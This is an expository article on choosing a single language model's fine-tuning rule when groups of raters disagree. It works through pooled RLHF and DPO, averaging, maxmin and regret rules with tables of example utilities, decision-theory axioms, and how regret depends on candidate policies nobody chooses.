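# Worst-case rules for training one AI model on raters who disagree

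## One model, several groups of raters, and the rules compared

Companies that build large language models usually finish training by tuning the model on human judgments. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes responses of that kind more likely. The best-known version of this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared standard. That is fine for arithmetic, but people want different things on politics, religion or how blunt a doctor should be, and one model has to answer them all.

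If the raters fall into groups with conflicting preferences, the developer needs a rule for deciding how far the model should lean toward each group. The obvious rule is to average across the groups. Under a worst-case rule, the developer instead judges each model by the group it serves worst and chooses the model whose worst result is least bad. There are several such rules because "served worst" can mean having the lowest utility or losing the most compared with the model the group would have picked for itself, and that loss can be counted in points or as a fraction. On one small table of numbers, these similar-sounding rules select models at opposite ends of the range.

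### From comparisons to a policy

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF in three steps. First, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on good example responses to get the reference model. Next, the developer samples pairs of responses, has raters choose between them, and fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, the developer tunes the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model is called a policy, written $\pi$, and it gives a probability distribution over responses $y$ for each prompt $x$.

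To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

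Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the sum of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over all comparisons. Here $y^+$ is the response the rater preferred and $y^-$ is the one the rater rejected.

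The policy then maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest score, even if the reward model's score for it was wrong. The best policy under the penalty has a closed form, with $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

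Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that drops the separate reward model. Turn the closed form around and the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward for the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the policy, in the form that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis give in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024):

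$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

RLHF and DPO fit the same preference model to the same pooled data, so pooling affects a small group of raters the same way in both.

### What pooling does to a small group

Suppose 80% of the raters belong to group A and 20% to group B. On some prompt, A's members prefer response 1 to response 2 90% of the time, and B's members do so 10% of the time. In the pooled data, response 1 wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, which the reward model fits with a reward gap of about 1.05 in favour of response 1. The pooled preference is 16 percentage points away from A's and 64 away from B's. With two groups, the pooled preference always differs from a group's own by the difference between the groups times the other group's share. Chakraborty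 and colleagues prove a similar bound for the parameters of the reward model. The error for a group is at least proportional to $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the group's share of the raters, and to a measure of how distinctive its preferences are.

Tuning the policy then magnifies the error. If the reference model was equally likely to give either response, the tuned policy favours response 1 by a factor of $e^{1.05/\beta}$, which is about 35,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The policy almost never gives the other response, even though it won a quarter of all the comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

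The effect on the reward model also appears in experiments. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two kinds of rater, mixed them in different proportions, and fitted one reward model to each mix. With equal numbers, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of two to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%. At ten to one, it was 42%, worse than chance, while accuracy for the larger group was 72%. The drop is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but its size is little guide to real rater pools, because the raters were simulated and the two sets of preferences were chosen to conflict.

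A group's influence on the pooled result depends on how consistently its members choose, as well as on its size. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response 1 only 55% of the time, while the other 40% prefer response 2 in 95% of cases. Response 1 then wins just 35% of the pooled comparisons, so the minority's choice prevails. Halpern and colleagues show that, with more than two candidates, unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda score, an old voting measure, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the response to a random alternative. Pooling therefore counts how often a response wins, but not how much is at stake for the raters who preferred another. Many developers also replace each set of conflicting labels with the majority's choice before fitting a model, which turns the 74% above into 100%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites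 earlier annotation research in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups.

### Policies against groups

A developer who wants to do better than pooling has to treat the groups separately. Let each group $g$ have its own reward function $r_g$, and define its utility from a policy as

$$U_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big],$$

the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy draws. A group, then, is a set of raters whom the developer treats as having one common utility function. The set of policies the developer could choose is the menu, $M$, and the highest utility a group could get from anything on the menu is its group optimum, $U_g^*=\max_{\pi\in M}U_g(\pi)$.

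The worst-case rule here averages each group's score over prompts before identifying the worst-off group, as the objective of Chakraborty and colleagues does. This allows a group to do badly on one topic if it does well enough on others. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. One policy gives group A 10 points and group B 0 on the first prompt, and the reverse on the second. Each group averages 5, so the worst-off group's score is 5. A second policy gives both groups 4 on both prompts, so its worst-off score is 4 and the first policy wins. If the developer instead identified the worst-off group on each prompt separately, the first policy would score 0 and the second would win with 4.

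The running example has two groups and four candidate policies. They range from P, which suits group A, to S, which suits group B.

| Policy | Utility of group A | Utility of group B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 2 |
| Q | 70 | 10 |
| R | 40 | 16 |
| S | 18 | 20 |

Group B gets little from any of the four, since its optimum is 20, compared with 100 for A. Each step down the table helps B and hurts A, and A loses more for each point B gains. From P to Q, B gains 8 points and A loses 30, while from R to S, B gains 4 and A loses 22.

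The example assumes for now that a point means the same for both groups and that zero has a definite meaning, such as a useless response. Pairwise comparisons alone cannot establish this, since adding a constant to every reward does not change any Bradley–Terry probability. The example also omits the KL penalty, which is the same for every group and so never changes which group is worst off.

### Rules from decision theory

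Decision theorists have studied tables of this shape since the 1940s. In their tables, the rows are acts a person might take and the columns are states of the world. The person knows the outcome of each act in each state, but not which state is the true one. Replacing the states with groups gives the table for raters. Maskin (1979) made this kind of substitution formally in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, treating each state as an individual whose utility from an alternative is the utility of the corresponding decision in that state. Theorems from one field can then be applied to the other, and Maskin used a known result about social choice to prove new results about decisions under ignorance.

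*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) traces the exchange of ideas between the two fields further back, to two papers by the economist John Harsanyi, from 1953 and 1955, which used the theory of choice under risk to build a measure of social welfare. The philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" also connects the two fields. As Gajdos and Kandil explain, an observer who doesn't know which position in society will be his own has to judge a society much as one judges an act with an unknown outcome.

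Averaging is the simplest rule to carry over. Give each group a weight $w_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose

$$\max_{\pi\in M}\;\sum_g w_g\,U_g(\pi).$$

Equal weights correspond to the principle of insufficient reason in decision theory, which treats states as equally likely when nothing tells them apart. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes average utility as the right target for a mixed population of users, on the ground that widely accepted axioms support it. In the running example, equal weights pick P, with an average of 51. P stays best until B's weight reaches about 0.79. Q is best from there to 0.83, R up to about 0.85, and S beyond that. Every policy on the menu is therefore best for some weights, so averaging can't select one until someone sets the weights.

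Maxmin utility does without weights:

$$\max_{\pi\in M}\;\min_g\,U_g(\pi).$$

Maxmin descends from the work of the statistician Abraham Wald. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) considers the loss from a decision under each possible true distribution, and proves that decisions which minimise the largest such loss exist under weak conditions. If loss is negative utility, minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the lowest utility. In the example, maxmin picks S, whose lowest utility is 18. This choice lowers A's utility from 100 to 18 to raise B's from 2 to 20, which makes A the worst-off group.

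The statistician Leonard Savage thought Wald's version "utterly untenable" for statistics and proposed another. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of someone with a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder costs 1 unit of utility in either case. Using the old one gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it isn't. Maxmin favors buying the new ladder, even if the old one passes a test, as long as the test could be wrong. For example, if a test is right 99 times in 100, following it has an expected utility of −1.09 when the ladder is defective, slightly worse than the certain −1 from buying a new one.

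Savage's remedy was to measure each act against the best act for the same state. He called the difference "loss"; most people now call it regret. Always buying a new ladder has a regret of 2 when the old one was sound. Following the test has a regret of at most 0.09, so by this standard the test is well worth heeding. For groups, the absolute regret of group $g$ is its optimum minus what it gets, and minimax absolute regret chooses

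$$\min_{\pi\in M}\;\max_g\,\big[U_g^*-U_g(\pi)\big].$$

The defective ladder corresponds to a group that no policy can serve well. Under maxmin, that group's scores alone can determine which policy is chosen, because they are the lowest under every policy. Regret counts only the losses that another policy would have avoided for that group. The drawback of regret is that the best policy depends on which others are available, so a policy that nobody chooses can affect the choice among the rest.

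Chidambaram and colleagues apply absolute regret to language models. Their benchmark for each group is the policy that training with the KL penalty would produce for that group alone. Because the penalty trades some reward for staying near the reference model, another policy can occasionally have a higher reward for the group. The regret is then negative, and they count it as zero. They also write the objective with a maximum over weights, $\max_w\sum_g w_g[\dots]$, instead of a maximum over groups. The two are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest term.

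In the example, the absolute-regret rule selects P, where group A's regret is zero and group B's is 18. Under every other policy, A's regret is at least 30. Because A has far more points to lose, a rule meant to protect the worst-served group leaves B with 2 of a possible 20 points and selects the same policy as the equal-weight average.

Minimax relative regret removes that advantage by dividing each group's regret by its optimum:

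$$\min_{\pi\in M}\;\max_g\,\frac{U_g^*-U_g(\pi)}{U_g^*}.$$

Relative regret can be used only when every group's optimum is above zero. Minimising the worst relative regret amounts to maximising the smallest share of its own optimum that any group gets. P now does terribly because B loses 90% of its optimum, and S does nearly as badly because A loses 82%. Q is best because B loses only half and A 30%. Voting theorists use a similar ratio called distortion. Halpern and colleagues define it as the best achievable average welfare divided by the welfare a policy delivers, in the worst case over all utilities consistent with the observed comparisons. Distortion is calculated for the whole population, while relative regret is calculated for each group.

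The last kind of rule comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They start from two urns, each with 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black; the other holds red and black in unknown proportion. People tend to prefer betting on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on, and no single probability for the unknown urn can explain that. A set of probabilities can. If black might have any chance between 0.4 and 0.6, then so might red, and a cautious person values either bet on the unknown urn as if its chance were 0.4. With groups, the set contains weights. Call it the weight set, $W$, and choose

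$$\max_{\pi\in M}\;\min_{w\in W}\;\sum_g w_g\,U_g(\pi).$$

A weight set with one member gives the ordinary average. A weight set that contains every possible weighting gives maxmin utility, because the least favourable weighting then puts everything on the worst-off group. Rules between these two treat the right weights as unknown within limits. Suppose A's weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. For R, the least favourable weighting puts 0.9 on B and gives 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 16 = 18.4. For S, where A is the worse-off group, it puts 0.9 on A and gives 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 20 = 18.2, so R wins by 0.2.

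The table shows the scores, with each rule's choice in bold. Higher scores are better, except for the two regrets, where lower is better.

| Policy | Equal-weight average | Lowest utility | Largest absolute regret | Largest relative regret | Worst average, A's weight 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | **51** | 2 | **18** | 0.90 | 11.8 |
| Q | 40 | 10 | 30 | **0.50** | 16.0 |
| R | 28 | 16 | 60 | 0.60 | **18.4** |
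| S | 19 | **18** | 82 | 0.82 | 18.2 |

Some of this depends on having only four policies. Savage allowed a person to pick an act at random, and a developer could do the same by drawing each response from R one time in thirteen and from S otherwise. Both groups then get 19.7, which beats S under maxmin. The weight-set rule would choose the same mixture, since the weights make no difference when both groups get the same value, so these two rules would no longer disagree. The regret rules would also choose mixtures. Absolute regret would mix P and Q, and relative regret would mix Q and R, so they would still disagree with each other and with maxmin. The running example uses only the four unmixed policies.

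### Where the analogy strains

Every group of raters exists, whereas a possible state of the world may turn out not to be the actual one. Someone who replaces an old ladder in case it is defective, when it is in fact sound, has wasted a little money, and the injury they feared happened to no one. But if a developer releases P, the people in group B are certain to get 2 points while those in A get 100.

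One of Maskin's conditions requires that splitting a state into several identical ones leave the decision unchanged, which he thinks best captures complete ignorance. That seems right for states, since dividing "the ladder is defective" into "defective on the left" and "defective on the right" gives no information about how likely a defect is. Maxmin and both regret rules meet the condition, but the equal-weight average fails it, because splitting group B into four groups with identical utilities changes its choice from P to Q. When the condition is applied to people instead of states, however, it implies that a group of ten raters counts exactly as much as a group of ten million. Savage saw this when he tried his own rule with people in place of states, and called the result "flagrantly undemocratic".

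Developers' uncertainty is also usually different from the kind the theory assumes. Gilboa and Schmeidler's bettor has too little information to form a probability. A developer can often count exactly how many raters are in each group but still not know how much weight each group *should* have.

The analogy is closer if the unknown state is taken to be the group of the user in a single conversation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defends regret because the developer must commit to one policy before seeing what the actual user prefers. Each conversation has only one user, and the developer doesn't know in advance which group that user belongs to. Over millions of conversations, however, the groups appear in definite proportions. If the developer knows those proportions, average utility is what the policy will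 deliver per conversation, and the case for caution needs a reason other than ignorance. This reading works best for a model whose future users are hard to foresee.

Savage's problem was also easier because the people in his groups, like jurors, shared one utility function and disagreed only about the facts, so their losses were already in the same unit. Groups of raters disagree about what is good, so the running example had to assume a common unit. Savage expected a group to accept his rule mainly when the largest loss was small, since no member would then think the choice a serious mistake. In the running example, the largest loss under that rule is 18 points, which is nine tenths of the most group B could have had.

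## What the axioms say, and why regret depends on options nobody chooses

Each rule does well by its own measure, so a single table of utilities can't show which rule is better. Decision theorists therefore compare rules by changing the table and asking whether the choice should change too. An axiom is a requirement about how the choice should respond, such as "renaming the groups must make no difference". Milnor's *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND Corporation memorandum that came out in print in 1954, used axioms to compare the rules of Wald, Savage and others. For raters, adding a row means adding a candidate policy, duplicating a column means counting a group twice, and adding a constant to a column means shifting one group's rewards.

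### The axioms

*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) restates the axioms in modern terms. The average with equal weights, maxmin and both regret rules all meet five of them. A rule must rank all the policies on a given menu, without cycles (ordering). The names of policies and groups must not affect the ranking (symmetry). A policy that is better for every group must rank higher (domination). A ranking that holds for a series of tables must also hold for the table they converge to (continuity). If two policies tie, choosing between them by coin toss for each response must rank at least as high as using either alone (convexity).

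Three more axioms divide the rules.

| Axiom | What it requires | Equal-weight average | Maxmin utility | Absolute regret | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | A new candidate policy leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | Meets | Meets | Breaks | Breaks |
| Column duplication | Counting a group twice changes nothing | Breaks | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Column linearity | Adding the same number of points to all of one group's utilities changes nothing | Meets | Breaks | Meets | Breaks |

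Row adjunction is better known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Column duplication is Maskin's condition about splitting a state into identical ones. The running example can test column linearity if group B gets an extra 50 points under every policy. Maxmin's choice then changes from S to Q and relative regret's from Q to P, while the average and absolute regret still choose P. Relative regret therefore breaks column linearity, and it also breaks row adjunction. However, its choice never changes when all of one group's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number, a property that is not on the list of axioms.

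No worst-case rule can meet all three. Suppose there are two groups, and P gives them (100, 2) while another policy gives them (60, 42), so both policies total 102. Column linearity allows subtracting 60 from each of A's utilities and 2 from each of B's, which leaves (40, 0) and (0, 40). These tie by symmetry, so the original policies must tie too. Row adjunction extends the tie to any larger menu. The same steps work for any two policies with equal totals, and domination then ranks a higher total above a lower one. This leaves only the equally weighted average, which breaks column duplication. Protecting the worst-served group therefore requires giving up either row adjunction or column linearity. Maxmin gives up column linearity, and absolute regret gives up row adjunction.

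The statistician Herman Chernoff, whose axioms overlapped with these, also arrived at equal weights for all states. He disliked the result enough to delay publishing it for a few years.

Column duplication has drastic consequences, although it looks like the mildest of the three. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz showed that a rule which meets it, along with ordering, symmetry and a dominance condition, can depend only on the highest and lowest utility that each policy gives. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short proof, which can be illustrated with groups. Suppose one policy gives three groups 10, 10 and 50, and another gives them 50, 50 and 10. The first two groups fare alike under either policy, so column duplication lets us merge them. That leaves (10, 50) against (50, 10), which is a tie by symmetry, so the rule ranks serving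 two groups well and one badly no higher than serving one well and two badly.

Convexity makes the highest utility irrelevant as well. The policies (10, 10, 50) and (10, 50, 10) tie by symmetry, and mixing them equally gives (10, 30, 30). Convexity makes the mixture at least as good, although its highest utility is 30 instead of 50. Repeating the step brings the highest utility down to 20, then 15, and on toward 10, without making the policy worse. Only the lowest utility still matters, so the rule is maxmin.

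Puppe and Schlag found a gap in this argument. Symmetry allows swapping two groups only if each could have the other's utilities. If group B's highest possible utility is below group A's lowest, a rule that ignores B and applies maxmin to everyone else also meets all the axioms. If the groups' possible utilities overlap, maxmin is the only rule that meets both the axioms and a further condition on mixing. In the running example, they overlap only from 18 to 20.

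Absolute regret comes from applying the same reasoning to a shifted table. Subtracting 100 from A's utilities and 20 from B's makes each group's optimum zero. The policies are then P (0, −18), Q (−30, −10), R (−60, −4) and S (−82, 0). Maxmin on this table picks P, the same policy that absolute regret picks on the original. Each shift equals the group's optimum, so adding a policy that raises a group's optimum changes every value in that group's column.

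### Chernoff's objection

Chernoff thought that regret's dependence on options nobody chooses disqualified it. Savage illustrates the objection with a customer who orders duck instead of chicken because the shop also has goose. The customer isn't buying the goose, so it seems absurd for the goose to affect the choice between the other two.

It is easy to prove that absolute regret allows this. Take two policies that divide two groups: X gives utilities $(a,b)$ and Y gives $(c,d)$, where $a>c$ and $d>b$. With only these two on the menu, X's largest regret is $d-b$ and Y's is $a-c$. Suppose X wins, so that $d-b<a-c$. Now add a policy Z that gives group B a utility of $d+k$ and gives group A so little that Z cannot win. B's optimum rises by $k$, and the largest regrets become

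$$X:\; d-b+k,\qquad\qquad Y:\; \max(a-c,\;k).$$

Y wins when $k > (a-c)-(d-b)$. So for any two policies that divide two groups, there is a third policy that nobody would choose but whose addition reverses the choice between them, provided utilities can go high and low enough.

In the running example, let T be a policy that gives A 0 points and B 60. Adding T to the options raises B's optimum from 20 to 60.

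| Policy | Utilities (A, B) | Largest absolute regret without T | With T | Largest relative regret without T | With T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100, 2 | **18** | 58 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Q | 70, 10 | 30 | **50** | **0.50** | 0.83 |
| R | 40, 16 | 60 | 60 | 0.60 | **0.73** |
| S | 18, 20 | 82 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| T | 0, 60 | – | 100 | – | 1.00 |

The choice moves from P to Q under absolute regret and from Q to R under relative regret, even though P, Q, R and S are unchanged and T has the worst score under both rules. The choice stays at S under maxmin and at P under the equal-weight average. How far the regret choices move depends on how good T is for B. Under absolute regret, P wins while B's optimum is below 32, Q wins from 32 to 70, R from 70 to 98, S from 98 to 120, and T above 120. Relative regret is more sensitive here, since its choice moves from Q to R once B's optimum passes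 25.

Removing a policy that relative regret doesn't select can also change the choice. Without P, A's optimum falls from 100 to 70. Q's largest relative regret is still 0.50, because B still gets half of its optimum. R's falls from 0.60 to 0.43, because A's 40 points are now out of a possible 70, so the choice changes from Q to R. The choice also switches between Q and R as policies are added one at a time. With only those two available, relative regret selects Q (0.38 against 0.43). Adding S changes the choice to R (0.43 against 0.50), then adding P changes it back to Q, and adding T changes it to R again.

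Randomising doesn't solve the problem. If the developer may draw responses from several policies, relative regret mixes Q and R and never uses P. Yet it uses R a third of the time when P is available and 69% of the time when P is not. Savage, who always allowed mixtures, likewise found that the effect occurs over whole ranges of numbers, not just in a few contrived tables.

Developers have reason to worry about who can add policies to the menu. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) studied the use of regret in planning energy infrastructure, where firms submit competing projects. They found that failures of independence are very widespread and leave the planner open to gaming. The same could happen in model training if someone who wants to help group B submits policy T, which has no chance of being chosen. Under relative regret, B would then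 get 16 points instead of 10.

### The same reversal in machine learning

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show with an example how little it can take. They compare three prediction functions on two data distributions, which represent groups. The numbers are risks (average losses), so lower is better, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number.

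| Function | Risk on distribution 1 | Risk on distribution 2 | Largest regret with $f_1$ available | Largest regret without $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | – |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | $0.5+\varepsilon$ | 0.4 | $0.5+\varepsilon$ | **$\varepsilon$** |

With all three available, the lowest risks are 0 on distribution 1 and 0.4 on distribution 2. The regrets of $f_2$ are 0.5 − 0 and 0.9 − 0.4, which both equal 0.5. The regrets of $f_3$ are $0.5+\varepsilon$ and 0, so $f_2$ has the lowest worst-case regret, by $\varepsilon$. Without $f_1$, the lowest risk on distribution 1 rises to 0.5. The regrets of $f_2$ become 0 and 0.5, and those of $f_3$ become $\varepsilon$ and 0, so $f_3$ now has the lowest worst-case regret, at $\varepsilon$ compared with 0.5.

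Almost anyone would prefer $f_3$ to $f_2$, since it is better by 0.5 on one distribution and only very slightly worse on the other. Minimising the largest risk, the counterpart of maxmin, picks $f_3$ with or without $f_1$. Agarwal and Zhang call that arguably the right choice, although they favour regret in general, largely because it discounts noise in the data. Their example works because $f_1$ is perfect on distribution 1. Compared with $f_1$, both $f_2$ and $f_3$ look almost equally bad there, so the tiny difference between them determines which one has the lower maximum regret.

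They suggest that this can happen in practice when the best functions for different distributions differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting. This is a concern for groups of raters because a developer estimates a group's optimum by training a policy for that group alone, and the policy may score well partly by exploiting errors in the group's reward model. Those errors inflate the estimated optimum, which raises every other candidate's regret for that group by the same amount.

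### Cycles between releases

Anderson and Zachary point out another consequence: if someone compares decisions two at a time by their largest regret, the preferences can go round in a circle. This can't happen with two groups and absolute regret, since for any pair the rule then simply favours the policy with the higher total. Three groups are enough. Let three policies give the groups these utilities:

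- X gives 5, 5 and 0.
- Y gives 2, 7 and 2.
- Z gives 4, 4 and 4.

Between X and Y, the largest loss for any group is 2 under X and 3 under Y, so X wins. Between Y and Z, the largest losses are 2 and 3, so Y wins. Between Z and X, they are 1 and 4, so Z wins.

A developer who tests each new model only against the one currently in use could therefore switch from Z to Y to X and back to Z, each time choosing the model with the lower maximum regret of the two. A permanent leaderboard isn't possible either, because a model's regret depends on which other models are on it. Galeazzi and Marti (2023) note in *Choice Structures in Games* that theorists describe regret for this reason with choice functions, which specify what someone would pick from each possible menu. Maxmin needs only a single ranking.

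### The independence that regret keeps

Adding a policy to the menu changes the regrets of the existing policies only if it gives some group more than that group's current optimum. In the example, T matters because it raises B's optimum. A policy that gives (60, 9) would raise neither group's optimum, so adding it would leave the existing policies' regrets and ranking unchanged.

This weaker condition is called independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, define an option as never strictly optimal if, in every state, something already on the menu is at least as good. Applied to groups, the condition means that an unchosen policy can affect the choice only if it is better for some group than every other available policy.

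The condition is central to the modern axioms for regret. Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) models a person who anticipates regret but may consider some states likelier than others. One special case changes Savage's rule to take the worst case over a set of probabilities instead of over every state, as Gilboa and Schmeidler did for maxmin. Puppe and Schlag observe that the weaker independence condition, which goes back to Milnor, reappears in Hayashi's model under another name.

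*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brought several of these models into one framework. In Stoye's axioms for minimax regret, as Anderson and Zachary explain them, two weaker conditions replace full independence. One is the condition just described. The other applies to menus where each policy gives every group the same utility, and it requires that adding another such policy not change the ranking of the rest. Minimax regret satisfies this second condition because all groups rank the policies on such menus in the same order.

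The axioms also include a condition about mixing, which takes the place of column linearity. Suppose half of all conversations will go to an older model whatever the developer decides, so the developer is choosing only for the other half. Absolute regret gives the same answer as before, because the older model adds the same amount to a group's utility under every option and that amount cancels out. The maxmin choice may change. If the older model is T, the overall utilities are (50, 31) for P, (35, 35) for Q, (20, 38) for R and (9, 40) for S, and the maxmin choice changes from S to Q.

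For a person facing unknown states, a bonus that arrives regardless of the decision seems like a poor reason to change it. It may be a good reason when the decision affects groups, because group B already does very well in half of its conversations, so giving group A more of the other half looks fair. Column linearity is therefore less compelling for groups than for states, and maxmin's violation of it counts less against maxmin.

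People's choices violate even the weaker independence condition. In *Maximin Safety*, Gulko and Leung (2018) describe an experiment in which 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over 6 dollars in cash. When the experimenters also offered an ugly pen to 115 other people, the share choosing the good pen rose to 46%, although only 2% took the ugly one. Regret rules cannot produce that shift. Gulko and Leung propose a rule that can. It compares each option with the worst one available instead of the best. In the running example, their rule picks R, because R gives A 22 points more and B 14 points more than the least each could get.

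Unchosen options affect the choice under absolute regret only because the rule minimises the largest regret. If the developer knew the right weights and minimised the weighted average of the groups' regrets, the choice would be the same as if they maximised weighted average utility. The weighted sum of the group optima would be the same for every policy, so changing it could not alter the ranking. Stoye treats violating independence of irrelevant alternatives in this way as the sign that someone does not have one definite set of probabilities. The argument doesn't carry over to relative regret, because dividing by each group's optimum in effect changes that group's weight.

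Some theorists have looked for a rule without any of these defects. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight desirable properties and notes that no common rule has all of them. An iterated version of minimax regret does, but only for decision problems that meet extra conditions, and Nordbrock gives examples showing that these conditions are needed.

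### What changes the menu of a real model

For language models, nobody intends to release most of the policies that set the benchmark. Chidambaram and colleagues, for instance, use single-group policies, which will usually be poor for everyone else. A model's regret therefore normally depends on options nobody chooses, and ordinary engineering decisions change those options.

The most obvious case is a new base model. It might be much better than the old one in a language that only group B uses, so that a version tuned for B alone reaches 60 points instead of 20. That version is T, and its existence changes the regrets of all the older candidates.

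Loosening the KL penalty also raises the optima, and not equally. Take one prompt with two responses that the reference model gives equally often. Each group gets nothing from one response and a reward of $\Delta$ from its favourite. A policy tuned for that group alone gives the favourite with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\beta)$, so the group's optimum is

$$U_g^*=\Delta\,\sigma(\Delta/\beta).$$

If $\Delta$ is 1 for group A and 0.2 for group B, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises A's optimum from 0.73 to 1.00 and B's from 0.11 to 0.18. A's optimum rises more in absolute terms, but B's rises more in percentage terms, by about 60% against 37%. If the candidates for release stay the same, loosening the penalty this way shifts the absolute-regret rule toward favoring A and the relative-regret rule toward favoring B. Engineers choose $\beta$ to keep training stable, but it also affects which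 group's regret counts for more.

Safety filters, by contrast, remove policies. Suppose a filter blocks the kind of answer that makes P so good for group A. The relative regret rule then selects R instead of Q, as it did above, and A's utility drops from 70 to 40 even though Q is still available. The rule switches because losing P lowers A's optimum, which reduces A's relative regret under R. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the filter is there. If P was good for A because it gave out instructions for making weapons, A has no claim to compensation. If the developer blocked a harmless answer out of excessive caution, A has a fair complaint, but regret no longer counts the loss of P because it is measured against A's new optimum.

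### A benchmark that moves or one that stays put

In reply to Chernoff, Savage agreed that a rule with this defect cannot claim to find the best act, but said that nobody he knew of had made that claim. He saw the rule as a rule of thumb for cases where "best" has no practical meaning. He also thought the effect far less strange for groups. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available, because the members who love goose now have more to give up if the committee serves chicken, and duck partly satisfies them.

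The same defence applies to T. Ten points out of a possible 20 is a tolerable result for group B, but ten out of a possible 60 means the developer is neglecting B in favour of others. If regret is supposed to measure what a group gives up so that one model can serve everyone, it has to depend on what the group could have had. In econometrics, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) likewise defines regret against the best feasible rule for someone who knew the truth.

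There is also some evidence that minimising the largest regret gives a lower average cost than its main rival, minimising the largest cost. Anderson and Zachary drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three decisions in two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.329 when they minimised the largest regret and 0.343 when they minimised the largest cost. The difference is only about 4%, and independent random costs are a poor model of groups whose preferences conflict.

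The defence is weaker for $f_1$, or for any optimum that is partly an artefact of training, and it doesn't address gaming. Anderson and Zachary mention the mean or median result on the menu as other possible benchmarks, but neither is stable, since adding T in the running example moves the choice from Q to R under both. A mean is easier to manipulate, because adding even a useless policy changes it.

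Another remedy is to fix the benchmark in advance. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, distinguish the menu that sets the benchmark for regret from the menu of options a person can still choose. Most earlier work assumed that the two were the same. Halpern and Leung consider people who make a series of decisions, each of which closes off some options. If the lost options also drop out of the benchmark, a person can plan to start studying tomorrow and then, when tomorrow comes, prefer to put it off again without having learned anything new. Keeping the lost options in the benchmark prevents such reversals as long as no new information arrives. When new information does arrive, as new ratings would for a developer, preventing reversals also requires a condition on beliefs. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under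 uncertainty*, also studies how far choices can depend on the available options and still be consistent over time.

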